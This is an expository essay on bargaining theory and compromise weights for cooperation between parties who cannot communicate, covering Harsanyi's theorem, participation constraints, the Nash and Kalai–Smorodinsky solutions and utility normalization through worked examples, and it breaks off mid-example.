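# Participation constraints and disagreement points in weighted-sum compromises

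## What Harsanyi's theorem settles and what it leaves open

A group whose members want different things can still act together if they agree on a shared objective. One simple method is to score how much each party likes each outcome, multiply each party's scores by a weight, add the results, and have everyone pursue the outcome with the largest total. The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known justification for this method in 1955, when he showed that under a mild condition any shared objective must be a weighted sum of this kind.

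Harsanyi's theorem does not fix the weights, and some weights give a party less than it would get by refusing to cooperate. Economists rule out such outcomes with a participation constraint, also called individual rationality, which requires that each party get at least its payoff under no agreement. The list of those payoffs, one per party, is the disagreement point. The compromises that the constraint allows depend on this point, but parties who have never met have no obvious way to settle it, because they have no talks that could break down.

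### Cooperation without contact

*Acausal trade*, a reference entry on the forum LessWrong, describes how two agents might cooperate even if they cannot reach each other, and so cannot reward or punish each other. Each would predict what the other wants and do it, expecting the other to reason the same way.

The best-developed form of the idea is evidential cooperation in large worlds, or ECL. Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, built it on a game that the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter devised. Twenty people each choose C or D without talking to one another. Choosing C adds $2 to everyone else's payoff, and choosing D adds $5 to the player's own. Whatever the others do, a player gets $5 more by choosing D. Yet each player gets $38 if all choose C and only $5 if all choose D. If the players know that they think alike about such puzzles,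 a player who settles on C has strong evidence that the others are settling on C too. Oesterheld concludes that this is a reason to choose C.

The second part of the argument comes from physics. If the universe is large enough, it contains many civilizations that can never exchange a signal, and some of their members presumably think about such games much as we do. If they care what happens in distant places, they are in Hofstadter's game. Each can do a little for the others' values at home while giving up little, and doing so gives them evidence that the others are doing the same.

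Many decision theorists hold that only the causal effects of a choice should count, which makes D the right choice. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, worries that agents' choices may correlate mostly with those of agents who already share their values, with whom they have the least to trade. *Evidential cooperation in large worlds potential objections*, an online list of questions and answers, separates ECL, which relies on direct correlation, from acausal trade proper, in which agents model each other and make their help conditional. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, sees no principled line between them. The distinction makes little difference to the choice of weights, since under either mechanism the parties have to arrive separately at compatible compromises.

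### Utilities and their units

The numbers that go into the sum are utilities. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that anyone whose preferences satisfy four consistency axioms chooses as if maximizing the expected value of some utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome. The numbers get their meaning from choices between lotteries (outcomes with probabilities attached). If someone's utilities for three outcomes are 0, 2 and 3, that person finds the middle outcome as good as a gamble with a two-thirds chance of the best and a one-third chance of the worst.

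Those choices don't fix the zero or the unit of a person's utility function. If we multiply all the numbers by 100, or add 7 to each, the person still chooses in the same way. This becomes a problem when we add different people's utilities. In an example from Oesterheld, one player likes strawberry cake four times as much as vanilla. This player's utility can be written as 4s + v, where s and v are the amounts of each flavor, or equally well as 400s + 100v. Another player likes both flavors the same, so s + v represents that player's utility. If we add 400s + 100v and s + v, the second player hardly affects the total. So "count everyone equally" has no definite meaning until someone chooses the units.

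A compromise weight is the non-negative number that multiplies a party's utility in the sum. Only the ratios between the weights affect the choice, and these ratios are meaningful only relative to the units of the parties' utilities, because doubling a party's weight has the same effect as doubling all of that party's utilities.

An outcome is Pareto-optimal when no feasible alternative would make someone better off without making anyone worse off. Checking this does not require a common unit for comparing different people's gains and losses.

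### Alice and Bob

Most of what follows uses an example that Treutlein adapted from the researcher Stuart Armstrong. Alice and Bob live in regions that cannot affect each other. Alice has 10 units of a resource in her region, Bob has 5 in his, and each can spend units on either person's aims. Alice's utility is the number of units spent on her aims in either region. Bob's utility has diminishing returns within each region: it is the square root of twice the units spent on him in Alice's region, plus the square root of twice the units spent on him in his own. Equivalently, and more conveniently for calculation, the marginal number of resource units needed to raise Bob's utility in a region equals the utility that region already produces for him.

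If both look only after themselves, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets √10, about 3.16. This no-cooperation point is wasteful. If Alice spends half a unit on Bob, he gains √1 = 1. If Bob spends half a unit on Alice in return, what he produces for himself falls from 3.16 to √9 = 3. Alice then still has 10, and Bob has 4.

Both utilities here are sums of separate contributions, one from each party's actions. Treutlein calls such utilities additively separable. The assumption is fairly natural when the parties cannot interact, since what Bob does in his region does not change what Alice's spending achieves in hers. But it excludes some preferences, such as caring about average well-being across the universe, or wanting at least one proof of a certain theorem to exist somewhere and not caring about a second. Separability makes compromise much easier for parties who cannot coordinate. Oesterheld shows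 that if every party's utility is additively separable, so is any weighted sum of them, and each party can maximize its own part of the shared objective without knowing what the others are doing.

### The theorem

In Harsanyi (1955), *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, the question was how a society should rank outcomes given its members' preferences. Oesterheld and Treutlein put the result to a different use. They ask what a group of cooperators should jointly maximize, and assume that the shared objective, u*, is itself a utility function of the von Neumann–Morgenstern kind. They then impose one condition on it:

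*If every party likes lottery P at least as much as lottery Q, then u\* ranks P at least as high as Q.*

It follows that there are non-negative weights λ₁, …, λₙ such that, up to a change of zero and unit,

u* = λ₁u₁ + λ₂u₂ + … + λₙuₙ.

The reasoning is short. Replace each lottery by the list of expected utilities it gives the parties. If two lotteries have the same list, everyone is indifferent between them, so the condition applies in both directions and u* must rate them the same. The rating therefore depends on the list alone. Expected utilities also average in a simple way: a coin toss between two lotteries has an expected utility halfway between theirs, for each party and for u* alike. A function of the lists that respects all such averaging is a weighted sum plus a constant. As for the signs, if Bob's weight were negative, a change that benefited Bob and left everyone else indifferent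 would lower u*, which the condition forbids. (Sometimes no such change exists, for instance when two parties have identical utilities. The weights are then not unique, but the group can still choose non-negative ones.)

Harsanyi's own proof contained an error, but several people have since given correct ones, including Fishburn (1984) in *On Harsanyi's utilitarian cardinal welfare theorem*. According to *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025), a shared objective that violates the theorem's condition only slightly is still close to a weighted sum.

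Harsanyi's theorem therefore settles the weighted-sum form, at least for anyone willing to give the group a single utility function, but it doesn't determine the weights. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, start from the theorem and have to add further axioms to determine them. The theorem's Pareto condition even allows a weight of 1 for Alice and 0 for Bob. Whenever Alice and Bob both like P at least as much as Q, Alice does, so an objective that consists of Alice's utility alone ranks P at least as high. In the example, that objective gives Alice all 15 units and Bob none.

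A stronger condition still allows very small weights. Pivato's *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem* summarizes several variants worked out by the economist John Weymark. If u* must also rank P strictly higher whenever everyone likes P at least as much and at least one party likes it more, the weights can all be strictly positive. But with weights of 1 for Alice and 0.001 for Bob, both strictly positive, Bob ends up with a utility of 0.002.

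The condition allows this because it restricts u* only where the parties' preferences agree. Alice prefers taking everything, (15, 0), to the no-cooperation point, (10, 3.16), and Bob prefers the reverse, so the condition does not restrict how u* ranks the two. The theorem treats no cooperation as just another lottery, and none of its assumptions concerns whether Bob would accept the arrangement. Harsanyi had little reason to add such an assumption, since members of a society judging its own welfare, unlike potential cooperators, are not deciding whether to join.

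### Weights for a point already chosen

People easily confuse Harsanyi's theorem with another fact about weighted sums. Plotting every feasible pair of payoffs, with Alice's utility on one axis and Bob's on the other, gives a set of points. If this set is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points, then every Pareto-optimal point maximizes some weighted sum of the two utilities, with non-negative weights that are not both zero. Geometrically, some straight line touches the set at that point and has the whole set on one side, and the slope of the line gives the ratio of the weights. Convexity is usually easy to achieve, because randomizing between two options gives expected payoffs in between. Parties without contact cannot observe the same coin toss, but if their utilities are separable, each can toss its own coin instead.

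*A fungibility theorem*, an online essay that credits its result to Armstrong, notes that the result, unlike Harsanyi's theorem, does not assume a shared utility function from the outset. The discussion under the essay raised a practical consequence of this difference, which is that a group whose rule always selects a Pareto-optimal point may still need different weights each time its options change. The Nash bargaining solution, which selects the outcome with the largest product of the parties' gains over the disagreement point, is such a rule, and Peitler and Schlag point out that no single von Neumann–Morgenstern social preference can account for its choices. Under such a rule, the weights only describe a choice the group has made on other grounds.

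This fact does not help Bob either. The point (15, 0) is Pareto-optimal, since any gain for Bob would make Alice worse off, and it maximizes the weighted sum with weight 1 on Alice and 0 on Bob.

### Why everyone has to use the same weights

Oesterheld argued that parties waste gains if each uses its own weights and leans somewhat toward its own side. Suppose two cooperators are in symmetrical positions, and each can either secure an amount x for itself or give the other slightly more than x. If both favor their own utility even a little and the difference is small enough, each will keep x, and both will finish with less than they could have had. Oesterheld was moderately confident that the point held in general but had no proof.

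Treutlein later gave an argument for using common weights when utilities are separable. If all parties maximize the same weighted sum, with every weight positive, the combined outcome is Pareto-optimal. If two parties use different weight ratios and the frontier of what each party can achieve in its own region is smooth, the combined outcome is not Pareto-optimal.

In the Alice and Bob example, the waste comes from using different weights in the two regions. Fix Alice's weight at 1 and call Bob's weight w. Whoever maximizes the weighted sum in a region produces utility for Bob until the marginal use of the resource per unit of his utility reaches w, so that region produces w units of utility for him and uses w²/2 units of the resource. Suppose that Alice works with w = 1 and Bob, favoring himself, with w = 3. Alice's region produces 1 unit for Bob using half a unit of the resource, and Bob's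 produces 3 using 4.5, which gives the (10, 4) of the earlier swap. That outcome is better than no cooperation, but it is still wasteful. At the margin, utility for Bob takes three times as much of the resource in his region as in Alice's, so some of its production should move to her region. If both use w = 2, each region produces 2 units for Bob using 2 units of the resource. Bob again gets 4, and Alice gets 11.

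Smoothness matters, as Treutlein acknowledges, because at a kink or corner several weight ratios lead to the same action. The example has such a corner, since Bob spends all five of his units on himself whenever w exceeds √10. If Alice uses w = 4 and Bob uses w = 5, they therefore act as they would if both used 4. The parties can then use somewhat different weights, but they cannot each choose freely.

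Requiring all parties to use the same weights is also weaker than requiring those weights to be equal or fair. Parties who all put a weight of 1 on Alice and 0.001 on Bob are using the same weights.

### What equal weights do to Bob

The obvious common weights are 1 and 1. Each region then produces 1 unit of utility for Bob, which uses half a unit of the resource. Alice gets the remaining 9.5 units in her region and 4.5 in his. She ends up with 14 and Bob with 2, compared with 10 and 3.16 without cooperation. This outcome is Pareto-optimal and maximizes a sum that meets Harsanyi's condition, and both parties use identical weights, but Bob gets over a third less than he would have had alone.

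Bob's loss comes from the units as much as from the weights. Doubling his utility numbers changes none of his preferences, but equal weights then have the same effect as w = 2 did before. On the original scale, the outcome is (11, 4), and both of them gain.

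## How a participation requirement narrows the weights

Equal weights hurt Bob in one set of units and helped him in another, so the weights alone don't determine whether a compromise is acceptable. It is easier to first find the outcomes that give every party at least its disagreement payoff, and then find the weights that lead to those outcomes.

### Admissible weights

Let F be the feasible set, which contains every list of payoffs, one per party, that the parties could jointly bring about. Suppose that F is convex, closed and bounded, and that it contains the disagreement point d. Bossert and Peters (1999), in *Efficient Solutions to Bargaining Problems with Uncertain Disagreement Points*, define the individually rational outcomes as those members x of F with xᵢ ≥ dᵢ for every party i. Compromise weights λ₁, …, λₙ are admissible if some outcome that maximizes

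λ₁x₁ + λ₂x₂ + … + λₙxₙ

over F is individually rational. Usually the weights have only one best outcome, and the word "some" makes no difference. It matters a great deal when several outcomes tie for best.

Admissible weights always exist under these assumptions. An individually rational outcome with the largest unweighted sum of payoffs must be Pareto-optimal, because any alternative that helped someone and hurt no one would also be individually rational and would have a larger sum. In a convex set, every Pareto-optimal outcome maximizes some weighted sum, so some weights lead to this one. The unweighted sum depends on the units, but any units work for this argument. If all the parties can gain at once, some set of positive weights gives every party a strict gain. The Nash bargaining solution supplies such weights, as its formula below shows.

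### The range for Alice and Bob

Alice and Bob's feasible set is convex if they may leave units of the resource unspent. Let r be the weight ratio, Bob's weight divided by Alice's. As before, each region produces r units of utility for Bob and uses r²/2 units of the resource. Alice gets what remains of the 15 units, so the outcome is

(15 − r², 2r).

This holds for r up to √10, where Bob's region runs out of the resource. If the disagreement point is the no-cooperation point, (10, √10), Alice does at least as well as that when 15 − r² ≥ 10, which means r ≤ √5 (about 2.24). Bob does when 2r ≥ √10, which means r ≥ √10/2 (about 1.58). The admissible weight ratios are therefore those from √10/2 to √5.

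At the lower end, Bob gets the 3.16 he would have had alone, while Alice gets 12.5 and so takes the whole benefit of cooperating. At the upper end, Alice gets the 10 she would have had alone, and Bob gets 4.47.

The Pareto-optimal outcomes form a curve on which Alice's payoff equals 15 minus a quarter of the square of Bob's. At the outcome for a given r, raising Bob's payoff by a small amount lowers Alice's by r times that amount. The two participation constraints cut off both ends of this curve, and the admissible ratios are the values of r along the piece that remains.

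Equal weights, r = 1, lie well outside the range. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives this kind of failure as the reason economists do not usually count maximizing the plain sum as a bargaining solution. Rules that normalize the utilities before adding them can fail in the same way, since they also fix r regardless of the disagreement point.

These limits also depend on the units of utility. Doubling Bob's utility numbers halves every admissible weight on his utility, so the range becomes 0.79 to 1.12, which includes equal weights, but the acceptable outcomes stay the same. Adding a constant to Bob's utility does not change the weights, because it shifts his payoff in every outcome and his disagreement payoff by the same amount.

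Changing the disagreement point can change the range of r that both Alice and Bob accept. If Bob's disagreement payoff were 4 instead of 3.16, he would need r ≥ 2, and the range would shrink to 2–2.24. If Alice's also rose, from 10 to 11, she would need r ≤ 2, and only r = 2 would be left. If Alice's stayed at 10 and Bob's rose above 4.47, no r would be acceptable to both.

The same thing happens with any number of parties, because a party's payoff never falls when its own weight rises and the other weights stay fixed. Let x be the best outcome before Bob's weight rises by δ, and let x′ be the best outcome afterward. The increase adds δ times Bob's payoff to every outcome's score. Since x originally scored at least as high as x′, x′ can become the best outcome only if Bob gets at least as much in x′ as in x. Raising a party's disagreement payoff therefore removes the weights that were least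 favorable to that party and never makes new weights admissible. This assumes that when one party refuses, everyone gets the disagreement payoffs. If refusals are only partly correlated, the limits on the weights can change.

### Kinks and flat stretches

For Alice and Bob, each r in the range leads to one outcome and each outcome belongs to one r, because the curve is smooth. *A metric on solutions of the bargaining problem* (2026) gives an example without a smooth curve. The feasible set is a quadrilateral with corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, ε) and (0, 1), where ε is a small number, and both parties get 0 if they disagree.

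Suppose ε is 0.1, and let r again be the second party's weight divided by the first's. The corner (1, 0.1) scores 1 + 0.1r and the corner (0, 1) scores r. The first corner is a kink, and it scores highest for every r below 10/9 (about 1.11), a wide range that includes equal weights. Above 10/9, (0, 1) scores highest. At exactly 10/9, the two corners tie, along with every point on the straight edge between them.

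The participation constraint excludes none of these ratios, since neither party ever gets less than 0. But every ratio except r = 10/9 gives one of the parties either 0.1 or 0. If the disagreement point were (0.2, 0.2), only r = 10/9 would be admissible, and the parties would still have to avoid both ends of the edge. No ratio of weights determines which point in the middle they should choose.

Kinks help parties who cannot confer, because a small disagreement about the weights does not change what anyone does. Flat stretches make coordination harder. Treutlein gives a case in which each of two parties can produce any pair of payoffs that adds up to 1, including pairs that harm the other party, and both get 0 if they disagree. The natural compromise is (1, 1). The parties can reach it if each produces (0.5, 0.5), or if the first produces (2, −1) and the second produces (−1, 2). But if the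 first produces (2, −1) and the second produces (0.5, 0.5), the total is (2.5, −0.5), which leaves the second party worse off than with no compromise.

Treutlein proves that, with additively separable utilities, such mix-ups still produce a Pareto-optimal outcome, and that they cannot occur if the feasible set is strictly convex, meaning that its boundary has no flat parts. Treutlein also doubts that the problem will arise often in practice. Each party's frontier can have only countably many flat stretches, so two parties are unlikely to have flat stretches with exactly the same slope. If they do, both may choose (0.5, 0.5) because it stands out as a Schelling point. The argument about slopes is weaker when the parties own the same kind of thing and value it linearly, as in Oesterheld's cake example.

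### Three people and two flavors of cake

The two cake lovers from the earlier discussion of units come from a three-person example by Oesterheld. The three know each other's tastes and can send each other cake, but cannot talk. Person 1 has the utility s + 2v, where s and v are again the amounts of strawberry and vanilla. Person 2 has the utility 4s + v, and person 3 has s + v. Person 1 owns one cake of each flavor, person 2 owns three vanilla cakes and person 3 owns one strawberry cake. If they all keep what they have, their utilities are 3, 3 and 1.

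They can all do better. In Oesterheld's example of a better division, person 1 gets one strawberry and two vanilla cakes, person 2 gets one strawberry cake, and person 3 gets two vanilla cakes, which gives payoffs of 5, 4 and 2. (This division is not yet Pareto-optimal. If person 1 swaps the strawberry cake for one of person 3's vanilla cakes, person 1 rises to 6 and person 3 stays at 2.)

A strawberry cake adds λ₁, 4λ₂ or λ₃ to the weighted sum, depending on who eats it, and a vanilla cake adds 2λ₁, λ₂ or λ₃. Maximizing the sum gives all the cake of each flavor to whoever has the largest number for that flavor. Unless there is a tie, at most two people get cake, so at least one person gets none and would have done better keeping their own. Oesterheld concludes that no assignment of weights reliably gives everyone a gain.

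With weights of 1, 1 and 2, each strawberry cake adds 1, 4 or 2 to the weighted sum, depending on whether person 1, 2 or 3 gets it. Person 2 therefore gets both strawberry cakes and a payoff of 8. Each vanilla cake adds 2, 1 or 2, so the weighted sum is the same however persons 1 and 3 divide the four vanilla cakes. Person 1 needs at least 1.5 of them to match the disagreement payoff of 3, and person 3 needs at least 1. All three people gain if person 1 gets more than 1.5 and less than 3. The weights are therefore admissible, but another rule is needed to divide the vanilla cakes.

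Choosing better weights doesn't help either. If λ₃ is large enough for person 3 to win the vanilla outright, person 1 gets nothing, and if it is large enough for person 3 to win the strawberry outright, person 2 gets nothing. All three can get cake only if person 3 ties with person 1 for the vanilla, which requires λ₃ = 2λ₁, or with person 2 for the strawberry, which requires λ₃ = 4λ₂. A small error in the weights usually breaks the tie and leaves somebody with no cake.

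The tie is also a coordination problem. Persons 1 and 2 both own vanilla cakes, so they are indifferent about who gets them at the same weights. If both send all their vanilla to person 3, person 1 ends up with nothing. If person 1 keeps all of theirs and person 2 sends all of theirs to person 1, person 3 ends up with nothing. A shared rule such as "split every tie equally" would work here, since persons 1 and 3 would each get two vanilla cakes, for payoffs of 4, 8 and 2. But the weights don't include that rule, and all three people would have to think of it independently.

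Oesterheld suspects that weights giving everyone equal gains exist when the parties' expected payoffs vary continuously with the weights. In the cake example, payoffs jump as the weights change, but more goods would smooth out the jumps. With a hundred flavors and sufficiently varied tastes, each person could be the best recipient of some flavors without any ties, and a small change in the weights would move only a few cakes.

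### The weights behind the Nash solution

If the range contains many ratios, the parties still have to choose one. The Nash bargaining solution selects the individually rational outcome that maximizes the product of the parties' gains, and one can derive weights from that outcome. Let x be the chosen outcome and g₁, …, gₙ the parties' gains at x. If some feasible outcome benefits every party, all these gains are positive, since a single zero gain would make the product zero.

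Now suppose the parties move a tiny step from x toward some other feasible outcome y. Convexity guarantees that the step is feasible. The proportional change in each party's gain is a small multiple of (yᵢ − xᵢ)/gᵢ, and the proportional change in the product is the sum of these. Since the product is already as large as it can be, the sum cannot be positive. It follows that

y₁/g₁ + … + yₙ/gₙ ≤ x₁/g₁ + … + xₙ/gₙ

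for every feasible y. So the Nash outcome maximizes the weighted sum in which each party's weight is the inverse of its gain, λᵢ = 1/gᵢ.

For Alice and Bob, the product of their gains is (5 − r²)(2r − √10). Setting its derivative to zero gives 3r² − √10·r − 5 = 0, so r is about 1.92. Alice spends about 8.15 of her 10 units on her own aims, and Bob spends about 3.15 of his 5 on hers. The outcome is (11.31, 3.84), a gain of 1.31 for Alice and 0.68 for Bob. The ratio of their gains is also about 1.92.

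The Nash outcome maximizes the weighted sum and also gives both parties the same weighted gain, which is each party's gain multiplied by its weight. Matveenko, in *Bargaining powers, a surface of weights*, credits the game theorist Lloyd Shapley with introducing such weights in 1969 and so linking the Nash solution to the utilitarian solution, which maximizes a sum, and the egalitarian solution, which equalizes gains.

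This procedure computes the weights last because each weight, 1/gᵢ, depends on the outcome, which depends on the disagreement point. If Bob's disagreement payoff were 4, the Nash ratio would rise from 1.92 to 2.12.

In the cake example, the product of gains is largest at a division with weights of 2, 1 and 4. At these weights, persons 1 and 3 tie for the vanilla and persons 2 and 3 tie for the strawberry. The weights alone don't determine the division, because the weighted sum is the same however each pair splits its flavor. Maximizing the product gives person 1 about 2.42 vanilla cakes, person 2 about 1.67 strawberry cakes, and person 3 the rest of both flavors. The payoffs are about 4.83, 6.67 and 1.92, so everyone gains.

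The Nash solution is also less sensitive to small errors. Treutlein notes that it varies continuously with the feasible set and the disagreement point, so parties who are slightly wrong about either will aim for nearly the right outcome. In the four-cornered example, changing r from 1.10 to 1.12 moves the weighted-sum solution from (1, 0.1) to (0, 1). The Nash solution in that example is about (0.56, 0.5).

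### Individual rationality in place of Pareto optimality

Nash justified the product rule in 1950 by showing that it is the only rule that meets four conditions. Rescaling a party's utility should rescale that party's payoff and change nothing else. Removing options that the parties did not choose should not change the choice (independence of irrelevant alternatives). If the problem is symmetric, the parties should get equal payoffs. The outcome should be Pareto-optimal.

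Roth (1977), in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, showed that a participation requirement can replace the last condition. If every party must get strictly more than its disagreement payoff, the other three conditions still leave only the Nash solution, for any number of parties. This is surprising because neither requirement implies the other. Giving Alice all 15 units is Pareto-optimal but fails Bob's participation constraint, while the no-cooperation point meets both parties' participation constraints but wastes resources.

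Set the disagreement payoffs to 0 and suppose that parties can always throw utility away, an assumption Roth shows to be harmless. Suppose that a rule picks z although another feasible outcome, t, is at least as good for everyone and better for someone. Multiply each party's utility by zᵢ/tᵢ, which moves t to z. The rescaled feasible set lies inside the old one and still contains z, so by independence of irrelevant alternatives the rule must pick z again. But by the rescaling condition it must pick the rescaled version of z, which gives at least one party less than z does. This is a contradiction, so no such t exists.

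The argument fails if z is the disagreement point itself, because shrinking 0 gives 0, so the gains have to be strict. *Efficiency-free characterizations of the Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solution* (2014) recalls a later result of Roth's, from 1979, that if we require only that nobody lose, exactly one more rule is possible, which is to always choose the disagreement point.

Treutlein reports that, without the symmetry condition, Nash's other conditions allow any rule that maximizes a product of the parties' gains, each raised to a fixed positive power. The powers act as bargaining strengths, and each party's weight becomes its power divided by its gain. For Alice and Bob, powers of about 0.37 for Alice and 0.63 for Bob give r = 2, and every ratio strictly between 1.58 and 2.24 results from some pair of powers. So without symmetry, Nash's conditions allow the same range as the participation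 constraints, except for its two endpoints.

A separate argument for the product applies to parties who can talk. When two players take turns making offers, their agreement approaches the Nash solution as they become more patient. Parties without contact make no offers, but they may expect each other to know this result, which makes the Nash solution a more likely Schelling point.

### The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution

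Independence of irrelevant alternatives is the most disputed of Nash's conditions, and it can have odd effects. Suppose two parties can reach (0.75, 0.75), (1, 0), (0, 1) or any mixture of these, and that disagreement gives both 0. The Nash solution is (0.75, 0.75). Now let (1, 0.7) become feasible. For any payoff to the first party, the second can now get at least as much as before. Yet the Nash solution moves to (1, 0.7), and the second party's payoff falls from 0.75 to 0.7.

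Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proposed a rule for two parties that avoids this. They replaced independence of irrelevant alternatives with a monotonicity condition, under which such an expansion cannot hurt the second party. The resulting solution moves both parties the same fraction of the way from their disagreement payoffs to their ideal payoffs, as far as the feasible set allows. A party's ideal payoff is the most it could hope for. In the example, this raises both parties to about 0.77.

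For Alice and Bob, the answer depends on what counts as an ideal. Rachmilevitch's *Bridging the Gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky Bargaining Solutions* gives the usual definition, which is each party's best payoff among individually rational outcomes. Alice's ideal is then 12.5 and Bob's is 4.47, the payoffs at the two ends of the range. Each party gets about 52% of the way to their ideal, and r is about 1.92, almost the same as under the Nash solution. Treutlein uses the best payoff in the whole feasible set, which is 15 for Alice and 7.63 for Bob. Each party then gets only about 19% of the way, and r is about 2.01.

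| Rule | r | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 1 | 14 | 2 |
| Bob's limit | 1.58 | 12.5 | 3.16 |
| Nash | 1.92 | 11.31 | 3.84 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky, ideals among acceptable outcomes | 1.92 | 11.30 | 3.85 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky, ideals in the whole feasible set | 2.01 | 10.96 | 4.02 |
| Alice's limit | 2.24 | 10 | 4.47 |

The whole-set version favors Bob because it counts the outcome where Alice devotes all her resources to him, which she would never accept. Rachmilevitch describes a condition requiring that outcomes that violate someone's participation constraint not affect the choice. The usual definition is therefore better for a theory built on participation constraints.

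Midpoint domination, another condition that Rachmilevitch discusses, narrows the range much further. It requires that each party get at least the average of its disagreement payoff and its ideal payoff. The parties could secure this average by tossing a coin to choose whose ideal outcome to bring about, so a compromise that gives someone less seems hard to defend. Alice must then get at least 11.25 and Bob at least 3.82, which restricts r to between 1.91 and 1.94. Both the Nash solution and the usual Kalai–Smorodinsky solution meet this condition in every two-party problem, but the whole-set version of Kalai–Smorodinsky fails it here because it gives Alice only 10.96.

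Treutlein prefers the Nash solution to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution for cooperation without contact, partly because it seems more likely to occur to distant strangers. Treutlein's Google Scholar searches consistently found more than ten times as many papers on the Nash solution, though Nash's fame may explain part of that. Treutlein also objects to how the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution treats parties with identical aims. Suppose three people must split a surplus of one unit between two aims, one shared by persons 1 and 2 and the other held by person 3. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each aim half, while the Nash solution gives the shared aim two-thirds because its gain enters the product twice. Treutlein thinks the even split is wrong, since persons 1 and 2 would have received a third each if their aims had differed. This objection is persuasive only if one agrees that an aim should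 count for more when more parties hold it.

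## First view: set the weights impartially

The parties can choose weights by a rule that treats everyone alike and accept whatever outcome those weights produce. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions instead start from the disagreement point and determine the weights last. If the parties check for gains, they do so only once, before anyone knows what situation they will be in. Some party may then lose, but accepting the weights may still have been a good decision, just as fire insurance may have been a good buy for a homeowner who paid for it for forty years and never had a fire.

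This view combines ideas from Harsanyi, from Oesterheld's work on cooperation without contact, and from philosophers who study how to compare different people's utilities.

### The case for impartiality

Parties who each favor their own side miss trades that would help everyone. Oesterheld gives a second argument for this. If all parties give some weight to the others but still favor themselves, their objectives differ, so they can keep trading after the first deal until their objectives coincide.

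This argument supports common weights, but common weights can still heavily favor some parties over others. The argument for impartial weights depends on how parties without contact could arrive at the same ones. Alice cannot propose weights to Bob, so she can only choose weights by reasoning that she expects him to follow too, and a consideration that appeals to her only because she is Alice will not persuade him. Oesterheld points out that if a party accepts a rule because the rule favors it, its acceptance is little evidence of what the parties harmed by the rule will do.

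*Commenting on MSR, Part 2*, a 2018 post by Lukas Gloor on the Center on Long-Term Risk's blog, calls this mistake "superrationalizing". It means believing that you follow a rule everyone could follow, when you chose it because of something peculiar to your own position. For example, people with popular values might decide that a rough guess at what others want is good enough. Rough guesses tend to favor popular values, so people with obscure values don't have the same reason to accept them.

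Harsanyi offered a more direct argument for equal weights. If you choose for a group without knowing which member you will be, with an equal chance of being each, your expected utility is the average of the members' utilities. Maximizing it gives everyone the same weight. But averaging utilities requires a common unit, so someone still has to choose how to scale them.

### Range and variance normalization

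A normalization rule sets the scale of each party's utility function based on the function's shape. The simplest is range normalization, which assigns 0 to each party's worst outcome and 1 to its best. It does not work for a utility function that lacks an upper or lower limit.

The rule works well for Alice and Bob. Alice's utility runs from 0 to 15 and Bob's from 0 to 7.63, so r, Bob's weight divided by Alice's, is 15/7.63, or about 1.96. The outcome is (11.14, 3.93). Both gain relative to the disagreement point, but this is partly luck, since the rule ignores that point.

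In Oesterheld's example of a beggar and a millionaire, range normalization counts their preferences equally, so the millionaire devotes half of a fortune to the beggar's aims and gets almost nothing back. Suppose the millionaire's region has a million units of a resource and the beggar's has one, and each party's utility is the sum, over the two regions, of the square root of the units spent on its aims. Each party's utility then ranges from 0 to 1,001, so the weights are equal and the parties split each region's resources evenly. The millionaire's utility falls from 1,000 to about 708, and the beggar's rises from 1 to about 708.

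The problem remains even when agents have equal resources. In another of Oesterheld's examples, one agent cares mostly about a state that is rarely attainable, while another divides all states into good and bad and can usually affect which kind occurs. If both agents' utilities are scaled from 0 to 1, most decisions can raise the first agent's utility by only a tiny fraction of a point but have a good chance of raising the second's by a whole point. The compromise therefore favors the second agent nearly all the time.

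*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2020) makes the same complaint about range normalization for a person unsure which moral theory is right. In its example, Sophie gives 99% credence to a utilitarian theory on which value ranges from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. She gives 1% to a theory that only forbids certain acts, such as lying. Range normalization makes a lie as bad on the second theory as ten billion lives of agony are on the first. Sophie should then refuse to lie to a murderer at her door to save her family, even if her credence in the second theory were 0.000001%.

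They prefer variance normalization, which divides each agent's utilities by their standard deviation across the options, so that they all have the same variance. If a random option attains the favorite state of Oesterheld's first agent one time in a hundred and is good for his second agent half the time, the standard deviations are about 0.1 and 0.5. Variance normalization then gives the first agent about five times as much weight, relative to the second, as range normalization does.

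The main argument for variance normalization is that it gives every utility function equal voting power. Suppose nobody knows how the total weight will be divided among the possible utility functions, and add a tiny amount of weight to one of them. On average, this improves the group's decisions as measured by that function. MacAskill and colleagues prove that variance normalization is the only rule that makes the improvement the same for every utility function. The result depends on counting how much each changed decision matters. If we count only how often the added weight changes the decision, a different rule equalizes voting power, one that scales utilities by the average difference between two random options. MacAskill and colleagues find the first measure more natural, as most people probably would, but choosing it is a judgment.

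Armstrong worked on the same problem with them and came to different conclusions. In *Intertheoretic utility comparison* (2018), an account of that work, Armstrong says that no rule was clearly better than the others in every way. Range normalization, which Armstrong calls the dumbest, had the best formal properties. Variance normalization failed a test that Armstrong cares about. If two possible worlds differ only in something that matters to nobody, such as the color of the ink on a proposal, the scale should be the same whether they are counted as one world or two. Armstrong prefers a rule that makes the distance from the average option to the best option equal for everyone.

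This disagreement matters more for parties who have no contact than for philosophers. If four people who worked on the question together could not settle on one rule, strangers who reason separately may not either. Choosing different weights would lose them some of the gains from compromise, even if every choice is impartial.

### The remote-controlled cake maker

The strongest argument for the view concerns when the parties check whether they gain from the compromise. Oesterheld makes it with an example of two agents and a distant cake machine. Agent 1 likes strawberry cake twice as much as vanilla, and agent 2 likes vanilla twice as much as strawberry. On day one they have no cake, but they know that on day two each will get two buttons that control the machine and can press only one. One button sends some cake to the agent who presses it, and the other sends 20% more cake to the other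 agent. The machine makes only one flavor, and the agents won't learn which until day two. They cannot talk, but they think alike.

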